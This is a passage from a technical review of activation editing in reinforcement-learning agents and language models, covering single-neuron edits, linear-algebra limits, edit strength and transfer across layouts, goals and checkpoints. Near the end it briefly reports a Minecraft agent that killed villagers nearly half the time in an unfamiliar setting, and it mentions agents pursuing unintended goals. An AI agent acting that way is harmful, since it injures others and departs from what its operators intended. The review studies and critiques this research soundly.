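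The backflip also differs from the eleven-channel edit in the maze, which gave every channel the same value. The backflip uses a separate value for each of its three neurons, so the designer of the edit can adjust three values independently, plus the duration. The person at the keyboard can only choose whether to press the key.

These behaviours are striking because Cassie was trained only to move forward. But the evidence is mostly videos, including one of a person combining several behaviours to guide Cassie through an obstacle course. The paper gives no success rate for the backflip or the jump. For the simple walkers, the team demonstrated the method on the best of five trained policies.

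### Were these the right neurons?

Neither the paper nor its appendix compares editing one neuron with editing several for the same behaviour. For example, Li and colleagues overwrite three backflip neurons but don't report what happens if they overwrite only one or two, so fewer than three might be enough.

They don't compare the chosen neurons with random ones either. This is a serious gap, because in a small network almost any neuron will affect the outputs if the edit is large enough. If the team had tuned a few dozen random neurons with the same care, some might well have braked the car too. The tests show that overwriting the chosen neurons causes the intended movements, but not that matching spectrograms is a good way to find such neurons.

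The paper offers one piece of evidence that the neurons are special. During the driving policy's training, the speed neuron matched speed more closely as the success rate rose, and the neuron for side distance matched better as the car left the road less often. But the team picked these neurons because they matched best at the end of training, so they were likely to have improved somewhat during it. Curves for other neurons would have made the evidence more convincing.

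In legged robots, the effect of an edit may also depend on its timing. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* describes a 2023 experiment on a walking controller whose network carries memory from step to step. Pushing its neurons' joint activity in the direction it was already changing shifted the robot's gait cycle. The same push had almost no effect later in the cycle, when it was at right angles to the direction of change. The policies in Policy Dissection have no such memory, so they may behave differently, but a constant value written to a neuron does not adjust for the phase of the stride.

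Li and colleagues tested the method only on agents that take continuous actions and receive lists of measurements. They leave discrete actions and image-processing networks, both of which the maze-solving agent has, to future work. They also warn that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety and that a person and a policy working against each other could be dangerous.

### Later work

Later research on drones seems to have developed separately. *Latent Activation Editing* presents its method as the first activation edit on a learned robot policy, although Policy Dissection came three years earlier. Das and colleagues, who replaced the person with a trained controller, don't cite Policy Dissection or compare their method with it, so we can't tell from their results which approach works better.

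Students on the UCLA RL Course (2022) tried the method on three MetaDrive maps. The PPO policy reached its destination on all three without help, but with collision costs of 17, 8 and 1. With a person again choosing when to trigger neurons, the collision cost was zero on every map. Each result appears to come from a single run.

The project's reported settings are more useful. It used values of −8.5 or +7 for neuron 1 to change lanes, and −20 for neuron 249 to brake. In the original paper's main driving policy, neuron outputs always lie between −1 and 1. If the same is true of the students' policy, and the code overwrites those outputs directly, the edits are many times larger than any output the neurons produce on their own, much like the +5.5 in the maze. That would make the missing comparison with random neurons more important.

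The students also added a two-neuron edit that brakes and changes lanes at once. It uses the same lane-change neuron at the same values, but for braking it writes −20 to neuron 20 instead of neuron 249. They don't explain the switch or report separate results for the combined edit. The switch may be a mistake, or the original braking neuron may not have worked well alongside the lane change.

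## What limits the effect of editing one unit?

Editing one unit was enough to make a simulated car change lanes, but Li and colleagues overwrote three neurons to produce a backflip. Editing one activation sent the maze mouse to some squares far more reliably than to others. Five things can limit the effect: the direction in which the unit moves the outputs, the agent's situation, other units that carry the same signal, the unit's other functions, and the strength of the edit.

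The limit on direction is a theorem of linear algebra. Small examples prove that the other limits can occur, but only measurements can show how much those limits matter in a trained network.

### One unit moves the outputs along a line

A driving policy might have two outputs, steering and throttle, each a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer (the layer just before the outputs) plus a constant. If an operator adds d to the activation of one unit in that layer, each output changes by d times the weight that connects the unit to it. Moon (2025) derives the same result in control theory terms in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, showing that when the output layer is linear, its weights are exactly the sensitivities of the outputs to the last hidden layer.

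Suppose unit 1 has weights of 0.8 to steering and 0.6 to throttle, and unit 2 has weights of 0.2 and −0.6. The operator wants to add 0.4 to the steering and leave the throttle unchanged.

| Edit | Change in steering | Change in throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to unit 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Add 2 to unit 2 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Add 0.4 to both | 0.4 | 0 |

Editing unit 1 alone makes the car speed up as it turns. A stronger or weaker edit doesn't help, because the two changes stay in the ratio 4 to 3. When both units are edited, their effects on the throttle cancel.

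Changing the steering alone takes two units but only one independent control, because adding the same number s to both units always changes the steering by s and leaves the throttle unchanged. But if the operator wants 0.3 more throttle and no change in steering, the edit has to add 0.1 to unit 1 and subtract 0.4 from unit 2. Adding the same number to both units can't do that, so an operator who wants to be able to make any combination of steering and throttle changes needs to set the two units separately.

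The same reasoning applies to any number of outputs, m. Each control has a list of m effects, one per output, and the operator can make any change that is a weighted sum of these lists. To make every possible change, the operator needs m controls whose lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Adding a unit with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 to unit 1 would allow no new changes, because its effect on each output is half of unit 1's.

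A unit in an earlier layer affects the outputs through later layers, so changing its activation moves the outputs along a path that may bend. That path might include the change the operator wants, but it can't include every small change in two or more outputs. More generally, producing every small change in m outputs takes at least m controls. If m controls have linearly independent effects for tiny edits, and the later layers respond smoothly, the operator can produce every sufficiently small change.

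These theorems concern exact changes, which many tasks don't require. The maze policy scores five actions, and their probabilities depend on four independent differences between the scores, so editing one activation can't produce every set of probabilities an operator might want. But to make the mouse go left, the edit only has to raise the score for "left" above the other four, and many values of a single activation may do that.

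### What a third unit adds

If the operator can also edit unit 3, which has weights of 0.4 and −0.6, there are three controls for two outputs, and infinitely many edits give the wanted changes of 0.4 and 0. The operator can start with an edit of 0.4 to each of units 1 and 2, then add any multiple of (−0.2, −1.2, 1) to the three units without affecting either output.

This freedom lets the operator avoid a unit whose change has bad side effects. If that is unit 2, adding 1/3 to unit 1 and 1/3 to unit 3 achieves the same intended result. The operator can also make the edit smaller by adding about 0.35, 0.13 and 0.23 to the three units, which gives a Euclidean length of 0.44, compared with 0.57 for the original pair. The spare control could instead be used to hold a third output steady, but one spare control can generally meet only one extra exact requirement.

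Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) point out in *Activation Flow* that robot arms have the same kind of freedom. If an arm has more joints than its task needs, infinitely many combinations of joint movements move the hand in the same way. A controller can pick the smallest, or it can add a movement that leaves the hand's motion unchanged but improves some other objective.

The freedom also means that a successful edit doesn't identify a unique direction for a behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that if some directions in a layer have no effect on the outputs, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect to a first approximation. In a network built from max(0, ·) units, like those of the corridor agent, the effects are identical as long as the edit doesn't switch any later unit on or off.

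The theorem applies more clearly to small policies than to the language models the paper is about. If a policy has 256 units in a layer and two outputs, then in any given situation the layer must have at least 254 independent directions that have no effect on the outputs, to first order. A language model scores tens of thousands of next words or word pieces, which is usually more than the number of coordinates in a layer, so such directions need not exist.

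Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector barely changed its effect on traits such as politeness. But the random vectors had length 1 and may have been much shorter than the steering vector.

### One control used over many steps

The limit set by the number of controls applies to a single step. Over several steps, an operator who varies one control can sometimes do more. For example, a single force can set both the position and the speed of a cart on a track, because the force changes the speed and the speed changes the position. The operator pushes the cart to get it moving, then brakes so that it reaches the right place at the right speed.

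Rudolf Kalman's test determines whether an input can bring a linear system to any state. Suppose the state changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where x is the list of state variables, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The system passes if the number of linearly independent columns among B, AB, A²B and so on equals the number of state variables. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) reviews the related problem of controlling the whole system while directly driving as few variables as possible.

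An activation held at one value doesn't get this benefit, and even a varying control may get much less of it. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) simulates systems with three to ten state variables that one freely varied input could bring to any state. When simplified neural policies set the input based on the current state, the states they reached formed a set of at most about three dimensions.

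Some control-theory work on language models treats the network's layers as time steps. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, 2025) shows that popular steering methods amount to proportional controllers, which apply a correction proportional to an error. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026), the controller can add any vector at every layer, so the number of controls does not limit its effect in principle.

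For a single feature, however, the edit that Skifstad and colleagues apply at each layer is a fixed vector multiplied by one number, the gap between the feature's target strength and its current strength. The edit changes thousands of activations, but feedback sets only that one number at each layer. Feedback can therefore improve how far the edit moves the activations along the vector, but it can't move them in any other direction.

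### The same edit can push in opposite directions

A unit's effect can also depend on what the agent observes. Suppose h is the activation of the edited unit, x is a number that comes from the observation, and the later layers compute

output = ReLU(h + x) − 2 × ReLU(h − x)

The corridor agent's units apply the function max(0, ·), known as ReLU. The table shows what happens when an operator raises h from 1 to 2.

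| x | Output at h = 1 | Output at h = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

While h is below x, the second term is zero, so raising h raises the output. Once h is above x, the second term lowers the output twice as fast as the first raises it, so raising h lowers the output. If the output were the throttle, the same edit would speed the car up in one situation and slow it down in another.

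The effect can reverse as the edit gets stronger. With x = 1.5, adding 0.5 to h raises the output by 0.5, adding 1 leaves it unchanged, and adding 2 lowers it by 1. An operator who tests only a weak edit could wrongly expect a strong one to move the output in the same direction.

The example proves that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. Reversals can't happen when an operator adds a fixed amount to a unit in the last hidden layer of a policy with linear outputs, because the weights from that unit to the outputs are the same in every situation. The same isn't true of overwriting the unit, because the size of the change then depends on the value being replaced.

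Moon works through networks of a few neurons and finds that changing the input changes which neurons matter most. Neurons also lose influence when they saturate by reaching a flat part of their activation function, where changing their input hardly changes their output. These examples are illustrations rather than evidence about trained agents.

Skifstad and colleagues used 50 inputs to the language model Gemma-2-2B to calculate how small changes entering each layer would change that layer's output. They then compared these effects between pairs of inputs on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated inputs scored up to about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle layers, where related inputs scored about 0.5.

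That suggests a good deal of stability, but the score would not reflect the reversal in the example. It compares only the directions in which a layer's output moves most, not the input changes that cause the movement, so it would still be 1 if every effect in the layer changed sign.

When an edit's effects vary between situations, one fixed edit needs more controls to work in all of them. An operator who wants exact changes to m outputs in each of N situations must meet m × N requirements. Tan and colleagues face this problem when they add one shared vector to a language model while it answers multiple-choice questions, each with four answer scores. Forty questions give 160 target scores. One of their models has 3,584 coordinates in a layer, many more than the 160 needed. They also confirmed that the effects were independent enough in every layer but the last.

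In the last layer, the method missed its targets in every run with four or more questions, even though it could change thousands of activations. The vector passes only through a rescaling step and a fixed set of weights, so it can only shift the four answer scores in a pattern common to all the questions and rescale each question's scores. For k questions, this allows at most 4 + k independent changes. Four questions require 16 such changes, but at most 8 are possible.

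### Old signals and unwanted effects

Even if an edit pushes in the right direction, other units that still carry the original signal may counteract it. Suppose eleven units each have an activation of 1 and contribute equally to the score for turning left. An operator can remove their total contribution by setting all eleven to 0, or by setting one to −10 and leaving the other ten alone. The single edit works in principle, but it requires a value ten times as large in magnitude as anything the unit normally produces. The maze network has at least this much duplication, since eleven of its channels track the cheese.

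Sometimes editing one unit cannot remove a signal, however large the edit. A network can compute the larger of two activations, A and B, as A + ReLU(B − A). If both are 1, setting A to −100 leaves the result at 1 because B is still 1. Setting A to 5 raises the result to 5, so editing one unit can strengthen the signal, but removing it requires editing both.

Editing a polysemantic unit causes a different problem because it changes several quantities at once. Suppose a robot's policy represents "obstacle ahead" as 0.6A + 0.8B and "ground slopes up" as 0.8A − 0.6B. To raise the obstacle signal by 1 through A alone, an operator has to add 1.67 to A, which also raises the slope signal by 1.33. Adding 0.6 to A and 0.8 to B raises the obstacle signal by the same amount and does not change the slope signal.

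The two-unit edit is also smaller, with a length of 1. Skifstad and colleagues prove that the smallest edit that changes such a weighted sum by a given amount changes each unit in proportion to its weight. If a feature has equal weights on 256 units, changing it through one unit takes an edit 16 times as long as the smallest one. This may partly explain why single-unit edits so often use values far outside a unit's normal range.

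Spreading an edit over many units doesn't guarantee fewer side effects. If a policy represents more quantities in a layer than the layer has coordinates, their directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one quantity also changes some others. Skifstad and colleagues steered the language model Qwen-2.5-14B towards truthful answers, which raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 53 to 76 but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 79 to 72.

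### Too weak or too strong

Even in the right situation, an edit has to be strong enough to change the behaviour without breaking the network. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) is the most detailed study of this limit for single neurons. It covers language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each layer in these models adds its results to a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

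A neuron in one of these layers multiplies a fixed pattern by its activation and adds the result to the stream. Editing one neuron is therefore much like adding a steering vector whose strength is the only thing that can be set independently.

Liu measures the strength of an edit by comparing the length of the added pattern with the length of the stream. If the stream is r, the neuron's pattern is v and the edit adds t times v, the relative strength is

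g = t × ‖v‖ / ‖r‖

where the double bars mean Euclidean length. Later layers rescale the stream before reading it, so what matters is how far the edit turns the stream towards v. For most neurons the two start out nearly at right angles. The alignment between the edited stream and the pattern, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is then

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

An edit with zero strength gives an alignment of 0. When the added pattern is as long as the original stream, g is 1 and the alignment is 0.71. The alignment approaches 1 as the edit gets stronger.

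Liu found that edits work between a trigger, where the behaviour changes, and a ceiling, where the text collapses into repetition or nonsense. One neuron in Qwen3-4B makes the model answer in Chinese instead of English, with a trigger at an alignment of 0.32 and a ceiling at 0.84. Another, in Llama-3.1-8B, makes the model multiply two numbers when the prompt asks it to add them, with a trigger at 0.3 to 0.4 and a ceiling also at 0.84. To fall between the trigger and the ceiling, the added pattern has to be between about a third and one and a half times as long as the stream.

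Liu also compared these two neurons with random ones, a check that the Policy Dissection experiments lack. For each of the two, Liu tested ten others from the same layer over the same range of relative strengths. None of the 20 produced the switch, and the models went on adding correctly or writing fluent English. So these two neurons are unusual, since a strong push on just any neuron doesn't have the same effect.

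Whether an edit takes effect depends partly on how many tokens the model generates. At an alignment of 0.28, the language neuron switched the model to Chinese from the first token, but at 0.20 the switch took 96 tokens. Edits to the arithmetic neuron, however strong, took at least eight tokens to have an effect. A short test can therefore make a slow edit look too weak to work.

Some neurons have no edit strength that changes behaviour without breaking down the text. In tests on random neurons, the text broke down at an average relative strength of 1.37 to 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models, but at only 0.31 in Gemma-3. In the other models, the language and arithmetic neurons only begin to work at about that strength. Gemma-3 also rescales the neurons' output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how far one neuron can turn the stream, whatever value its activation is set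 to. A neuron very near the end of a network may also have too few layers after it for the edit to change behaviour.

The formula for alignment follows from geometry, and it closely matched the measurements. Liu acknowledges that the rule that control is possible when the trigger lies below the ceiling is nearly true by definition. Researchers need to test whether they can predict the two thresholds before making the edit.

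Liu tested this on 15 neurons linked to other behaviours. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the network. The overall average error is about a quarter of the width of the language neuron's window, so the prediction is useful but rough. Liu also predicted whether each neuron had a usable window and was right for 11 of the 15. Always predicting "yes" would have been right for 10, so this is very weak evidence that the method can tell which neurons will work. Liu cannot calculate the trigger from the weights and estimates it from the type of behaviour.

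It isn't clear exactly why strong edits break a model. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a language model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. But the theorem isn't specific to strong edits, and text stays coherent inside Liu's window, so being in such a state can't be the whole explanation. The state's distance from those that prompts can produce may matter more, but the paper leaves that question to future work.

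Liu's numbers don't apply directly to game-playing or robot policies, because the formula depends on the rescaling of the residual stream, which many small policies don't have. The general pattern may well still hold, since scaling up a steering vector too far also made the maze mouse's action probabilities nonsensical.

The arithmetic neuron also shows why an operator shouldn't rely on the effects of tiny edits to predict those of large ones. Calculations based on tiny edits are exact for those edits but can be badly wrong for larger ones. The neuron's immediate effect on the choice between adding and multiplying is close to zero, and it came last when 61 neurons were ranked by that effect, yet a stronger edit to it changes the operation.

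### When one neuron is enough

Despite these limits, a single neuron may still be enough to control a choice with only one dimension, where the operator wants to move one number up or down. The theorem then requires just one control with a non-zero effect, and a large network may have many candidates.

Earlier measurements gave some reason to expect single neurons to matter less in larger models. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) found much smaller average effects in LLaMA-2 models than in the older and smaller BERT models. But an average over many neurons is weak evidence about the most influential ones, and BERT and LLaMA-2 differ in more than size.

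In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found influential neurons in five language models with 8 billion to 109 billion parameters. They gave each model equal amounts of good and bad news about 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell each stock. The score is the number of "buy" answers minus "sell" answers, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1. For each candidate neuron, they estimated the settings on part of the stock list and tested them on the rest. They then chose the neuron with the smallest test errors and re-estimated its settings on the full list, so no stocks were set aside to check the main results independently.

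In all five models, increasing the edit moved the score steadily in one direction. In four of them, the score covered nearly the full range from −1 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, at least four neurons could each move the score across the whole range, as expected if any neuron with a suitable effect can control a one-dimensional choice.

Editing a single neuron can also compare well with larger edits. Park and colleagues tested two standard steering methods that change between 3,840 and 40,960 activations per token. In DeepSeek-R1-14B, these methods covered a wider range of scores than the single neuron, which reached only −0.82 to 0.62. In Llama-4-Scout, however, one of these methods could not push the score below −0.37, while the single neuron reached −0.91.

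The single-neuron edits caused no statistically significant losses in 105 comparisons on tests of other abilities, while the two larger edits caused four and two such losses. This is decent evidence that one neuron can be enough and that editing more units can do more harm. But the difference is small, and 14 of the 105 single-neuron comparisons involved no edit because two models were already neutral. The tests also used moderate settings, with target scores between −0.3 and 0.3, so they don't show what happens near the ends of the range.

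The neuron controls the model's overall tendency to buy or sell. In Qwen3-8B, bringing the score to neutral moved the balance of evidence at which the model switched from selling to buying, but hardly changed how strongly it responded to better or worse evidence. Park and colleagues say that the edit cannot control individual companies or sectors separately. An investor who wanted the model to be more positive about banks and more negative about airlines would need at least a second control.

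The right setting also depends on the task. To make Qwen3-8B neutral in the original test, Park and colleagues added −11.44 to the neuron's activation. When the model had to search through company earnings calls before deciding, they had to add −34.42 to the same neuron.

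## Why can an edit that works in one environment fail in another?

Whoever designs an activation edit picks its place and value by watching one network in a limited set of situations, so a change in the situation or in the network can spoil the edit. Four kinds of change need separate treatment:

- a new layout, with walls, obstacles or other players in different places
- new objects or goals
- a later checkpoint, meaning a copy of the network saved after more training
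- a different network, trained separately

A new layout changes the other activations that the edit combines with, even though the weights stay the same. More training changes the weights, so the same value can have a larger or smaller effect. In a separately trained network, the unit with the same index usually does something unrelated.

There is little evidence on how well edits transfer. Several teams have tested a fixed edit in many layouts, but only one seems to have tested a fixed edit across tasks. Nobody seems to have applied an agent's edit unchanged to a later checkpoint or a separately trained network.

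### Shared channels for four targets

The University of Cape Town study of a key-collecting agent, a 2026 master's thesis supervised by Jonathan Shock, is the most detailed account of how an agent's goals affect what an edit does. The agent plays Heist, a game from Procgen, the same collection of randomly generated games as the cheese maze. It has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. The network has five convolutional layers instead of the cheese network's fifteen, and trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

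The cheese network has eleven channels that track its one goal object. A network with four targets might have a separate group of channels for each. To test this, the Cape Town team built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm and recorded a single walk through it. For every step, they made four versions of the image that were identical except for the object, which was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. They then averaged each channel's activations over all its positions.

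The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. During the walk, a channel's average activations for the four objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a channel can follow nearly the same curve for every object and still be more active for one than for another. The team concluded that the size of the activation indicates the current target.

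The correlations alone are weak support for this because the four pictures were identical apart from one object, so most channels would probably have followed similar curves however the network represented its targets. The steady gaps between the curves are better evidence. The sharing doesn't extend to the first layer, where the team found five channels that each detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five that detect the red key and three that detect the gem.

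### Adding one number to a whole layer

If activation size indicates the target, adding a constant to a layer should change the target. The team tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, and shuffled the objects between trials.

| Layer | Added to every activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | nothing | blue key first, 93% |
| Fourth | +4.8 | green key first, 94% |
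| Fourth | −5.8 | red key first, 52% |
| Second | +0.30 | red key first, 75% |
| Second | +0.40 | gem first, 12% |

With only one independent control, the operator can only raise or lower the whole layer together, and can select only the targets that this happens to produce. The gem was easiest to select from the first layer, where its selection rate reached 50%, but the rate never exceeded 3% in the fourth layer.

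The settings don't carry over between layers either. Getting the red key takes a negative value in the fourth layer and a positive one, about a nineteenth of the size, in the second. The team acknowledges that it is hard to predict which value will select which target. At extreme values, the agent also more often failed to collect anything.

Their explanation is that negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When it collects an object, the activations around that spot jump from strongly negative to near zero. Over an episode, one fourth-layer channel's average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive number would therefore make the start of the game look like a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next. This doesn't explain why a large negative number leads to the red key, and the team isn't sure why it does.

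If the explanation is right, the value that selects a given key should depend on how much of the game is left. In a level with only two keys, the activations would start closer to zero, and +4.8 might overshoot. The reported trials can't settle this because they varied which arm each object was in but kept the maze's shape and the number of objects the same.

### Blanking out parts of the maze

A second edit worked better when the objects moved. The team held the activations at zero throughout three of the four arms. In this network, zero seems to mean that nothing is left to collect there. The agent could still walk anywhere, but in every test it went to the arm the team had not edited.

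When the objects were shuffled, the agent still avoided a blanked-out arm, whichever object was in it. The edit therefore makes the agent avoid a place rather than an object. It still works after the objects are shuffled, but an operator who wants the agent to go to the green key has to know where the key is.

Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to make the agent avoid a region 100% of the time. The team found these 13 by starting with all 32 and discarding those they could do without. Removing one channel from this set lowered the success rate by up to 25%, so the 13 are less interchangeable than the cheese channels, where zeroing channel 55 made little difference. Other sets may also work, because discarding channels in a different order could leave a different group.

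All 13 channels get the same value, so the operator can choose only which arms to blank out. In the cross maze, this means four on/off choices.

### A new layout

Changing the layout is the easiest test, and fixed edits have had mixed results on it. In the single-goal maze, Mini and colleagues could reliably redirect the mouse to the upper right, but less reliably to other places.

Das and colleagues tested edits that shifted a drone controller's activations by a constant amount along the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature. They ran the tests in 1,000 random arrangements of starts, goals and obstacles. When the task was to follow a set speed, the error fell slightly, from 0.322 to 0.305 metres per second, and 99% of flights stayed free of collisions. When the task was to fly in a square formation, the error rose from 0.280 to 0.466, only 22.3% of flights were free of collisions,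 and no drone reached its goal safely.

The difference probably comes from the task more than from the layouts, which were random in both cases. A drone's place in the square may be to its left or its right, so no constant push works for both. The same dependence on the agent's situation made one edit push in opposite directions in the small network examples, and here it occurs within every layout as well as between layouts.

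The strongest evidence that a fixed edit can survive new surroundings comes from Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*. They worked with robot policies that turn camera images, and in most cases a written instruction, into arm movements. Their edit multiplies a layer's activations by a fixed matrix. To build it, they run the robot 15 times on a task, record the activations, and separate the successful runs from the failed ones. For each group, they compute a matrix (a conceptor) that gives every direction in the layer a weight between 0 and 1:

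weight = λ / (λ + 1/α²)

Here λ is how much the activations vary along that direction, and α is a setting. Directions with a lot of variation get a weight near 1.

The team then combines the two matrices to favour directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. If a direction has weight s for successes and f for failures, its combined weight is

c = 1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1)

The value of c is 0.82 for the "success" direction (s = 0.9, f = 0.1) and 0.10 for the shared direction (s = f = 0.9). The edit then multiplies the activations along each direction by 1 − β + βc, where β is the edit strength. At β = 0.1, activations keep 98% of their size along the "success" direction and 91% along the shared one.

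The edit is therefore mild. At β = 0.1, it can't enlarge any direction, and it can shrink one by at most a tenth. β values of 0.1 or 0.3 worked best in over 90% of cases. The edit changes many units, but once the team has fitted the matrix, an operator can adjust only β.

RoboCasa, one of the test environments, generates a new kitchen for every run, with different placements, textures, lighting and versions of the objects. The team fitted a separate matrix for each of seven kitchen tasks and tested it in kitchens they had not used for fitting. The mean success rate rose from 40% to 55% for one policy, from 59% to 75% for another and from 32% to 45% for a third.

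These gains may be somewhat too high, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the team chose the settings using the fitting runs or picked the best result among the test runs. But the team also tried matrices with the same weights on random directions, again reporting the best settings. In the policy that started at 59%, the random matrices gave 58%. Picking the best settings therefore probably explains little of the improvement, and it seems that a fixed edit can work in rooms it was not fitted to.

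Real surroundings are a harder test of an edit than simulated ones. *Latent Activation Editing* trained an editor only in simulation, and the editor then steered real drones past obstacles that the unedited policy hit. But the editor computes a new edit at each risky moment, so its success is weak evidence about whether a fixed edit would transfer.

### New objects and goals

Miao and colleagues also applied matrices fitted on one task to other tasks, which is the most direct test of a change in goal. They report that a matrix from another task often helped about as much as one fitted to the task itself, and sometimes more. But for each task they list only the two best sources out of six or nine, so the results don't show how well a typical matrix from another task would work.

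Some of the published gains are also impossible. The robot opened a drawer in 53% of unedited runs, and the best borrowed matrix reportedly added 60 percentage points, for a total of 113%. At least six of the 17 tasks have this problem. The numbers would make sense if the team had subtracted the success rate of the task the matrix came from instead of the task it was applied to. If so, the best borrowed matrix added about 20 points on four of the seven kitchen tasks and made little difference on the other three. That would still be some evidence of transfer, but much less than the paper reports.

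Miao and colleagues attribute the transfer to tasks failing in similar ways. When the failed runs of two tasks varied along similar directions, a matrix from one tended to help more on the other, with a correlation of 0.30 on one set of tasks and 0.49 on the kitchen tasks. Similarity between successful runs did not predict transfer. The explanation is plausible because suppressing the activations behind a clumsy grasp could help with many objects. But if the correlations use the same gains as the table, they have the same problem as the table.

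The Heist results suggest one way an edit can fail when the goal changes. In that network, the team could send the agent to different objects by writing different values to the same place in one channel. An operator who had tested only one value with one object might think they had found the channel for that object, but the same value could send the agent somewhere else with other objects in the maze.

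Changing the opponent seems to disrupt an edit less. In simulated football, an edit that Poupart and colleagues fitted against one team also increased passing against other teams.

The unedited agent may also behave differently in a new environment. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. Such agents often pursue unintended goals. If an edited agent goes to the wrong object in a new environment, the edit may have failed, or the underlying policy may have switched to a goal that the edit was not meant to counter. Distinguishing between these explanations requires running the unedited agent in the same environment.

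### A later checkpoint

The Cape Town team saved 60 checkpoints during training but ran most of their experiments on one. They confirmed that negative activations also mark unvisited regions at other checkpoints, though the details of individual channels drift. An edit that blanks out a region across the whole layer might therefore still work after more training, but the list of 13 channels might need updating. The team doesn't report testing either edit at other checkpoints.

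Miao and colleagues tested five checkpoints of one robot policy, but they searched for a new edit at each. Their results show that the method works at several stages of training, but they don't show that any particular edit does. The best edit for opening a mixer was a matrix at the first four checkpoints and an added vector at the last, with success rates between 80% and 87% throughout.

*MultiSTEVE-1s* examines instruction-following Minecraft agents, all built by further training of an earlier model. Several attention heads, which determine how much each earlier input counts, kept their roles through this training. But how strongly they responded to the same video frame varied a lot between agents and between checkpoints. This suggests that an edit may still target the right part of the network after further training but have the wrong strength, in which case an operator could keep the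 edit and readjust its strength.

Some kinds of representation also settle earlier in training than others. In the navigation agents of *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), single units developed simple maps of space early, and sensitivity to landmarks came later. A representation of the agent's route, visible only in the joint activity of many units, was still developing after that. An edit to a single unit's map might therefore last longer than an edit to the route, which may be what the operator wants to control. Nobody has tested this by editing the agents.

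### A different network

Even two networks that behave identically can require different edits. Exchanging units A and C in the corridor agent, along with all their weights, leaves its behavior unchanged, but the first unit now responds to food on the right and the third to food on the left. With food on the left, overwriting the first unit with 6 made the original agent more certain to go left. In the rearranged agent, the same edit raises the score for going right to 12, against 4 for going left, so the agent walks away from the food.

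Nothing in training makes separate networks put the same function in the same unit, so a unit's number is almost useless outside the network it came from. The procedure for finding the unit might carry over. Poupart and colleagues fitted new edits for each of three chess policies, which imitate players of different strengths. All three policies improved, though the best method varied.

Even the method for finding an edit can fail if networks represent their goals differently. Searching the later layers of the Heist network for separate "green key channels", as Mini and colleagues did for cheese, would turn up none. The Cape Town team suggests that having several goals leads a network to share channels among them, but their network was also much shallower and had an unlimited supply of training levels, so the number of goals may not be the reason.

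The team tested whether the shared channels were just polysemantic, with separate features for each target mixed together. They trained five sparse autoencoders on each of two layers, giving each autoencoder four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent performed about as well with the autoencoders' reconstructed activations as with the originals, but no target-specific features appeared. One feature could still send the agent to different objects depending on its value.

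This makes ordinary mixing less likely, but doesn't rule it out. A sparse autoencoder gains little by splitting a signal that varies only in size, because one feature can represent it at different strengths. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) reports a number of interpretable features in a network trained on a simple task, so the result doesn't mean that sparse autoencoders fail on agents in general.

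In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), single channels matched particular planned actions slightly better than sparse-autoencoder features did. The features scored 5.9% lower on average on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. So a single channel may be the right thing to edit in the Sokoban network, while in Heist the channel's value matters as much as the choice of channel.

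Networks with the same design can behave differently. Some of the agents in *MultiSTEVE-1s* came from training runs that differed by one flipped bit, and they behaved almost as differently from each other as agents with different random starting weights and data. In one unfamiliar setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time, although the agents were similarly capable at familiar tasks. An edit that prevents the killing in one agent would need testing again in another, even if the two were trained almost identically.

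### Values the network never produces

An edit may be more fragile when it sets activations to values that the network doesn't produce on its own. Training shapes how the later layers respond to the activations they normally receive. Their responses to other values are a by-product that training never corrected. These responses may happen to be useful in the mazes where someone tuned the edit, but there is less reason to expect them to stay useful when the other activations change.

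Many of the edits that redirect agents are of this kind, including the +5.5 in the cheese maze. In Heist, changing one channel at one location could redirect the agent, but most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The Heist team treats these single-location edits as a probe of what the weights can do, and relies more on the blanking experiment, where zero is a normal value.

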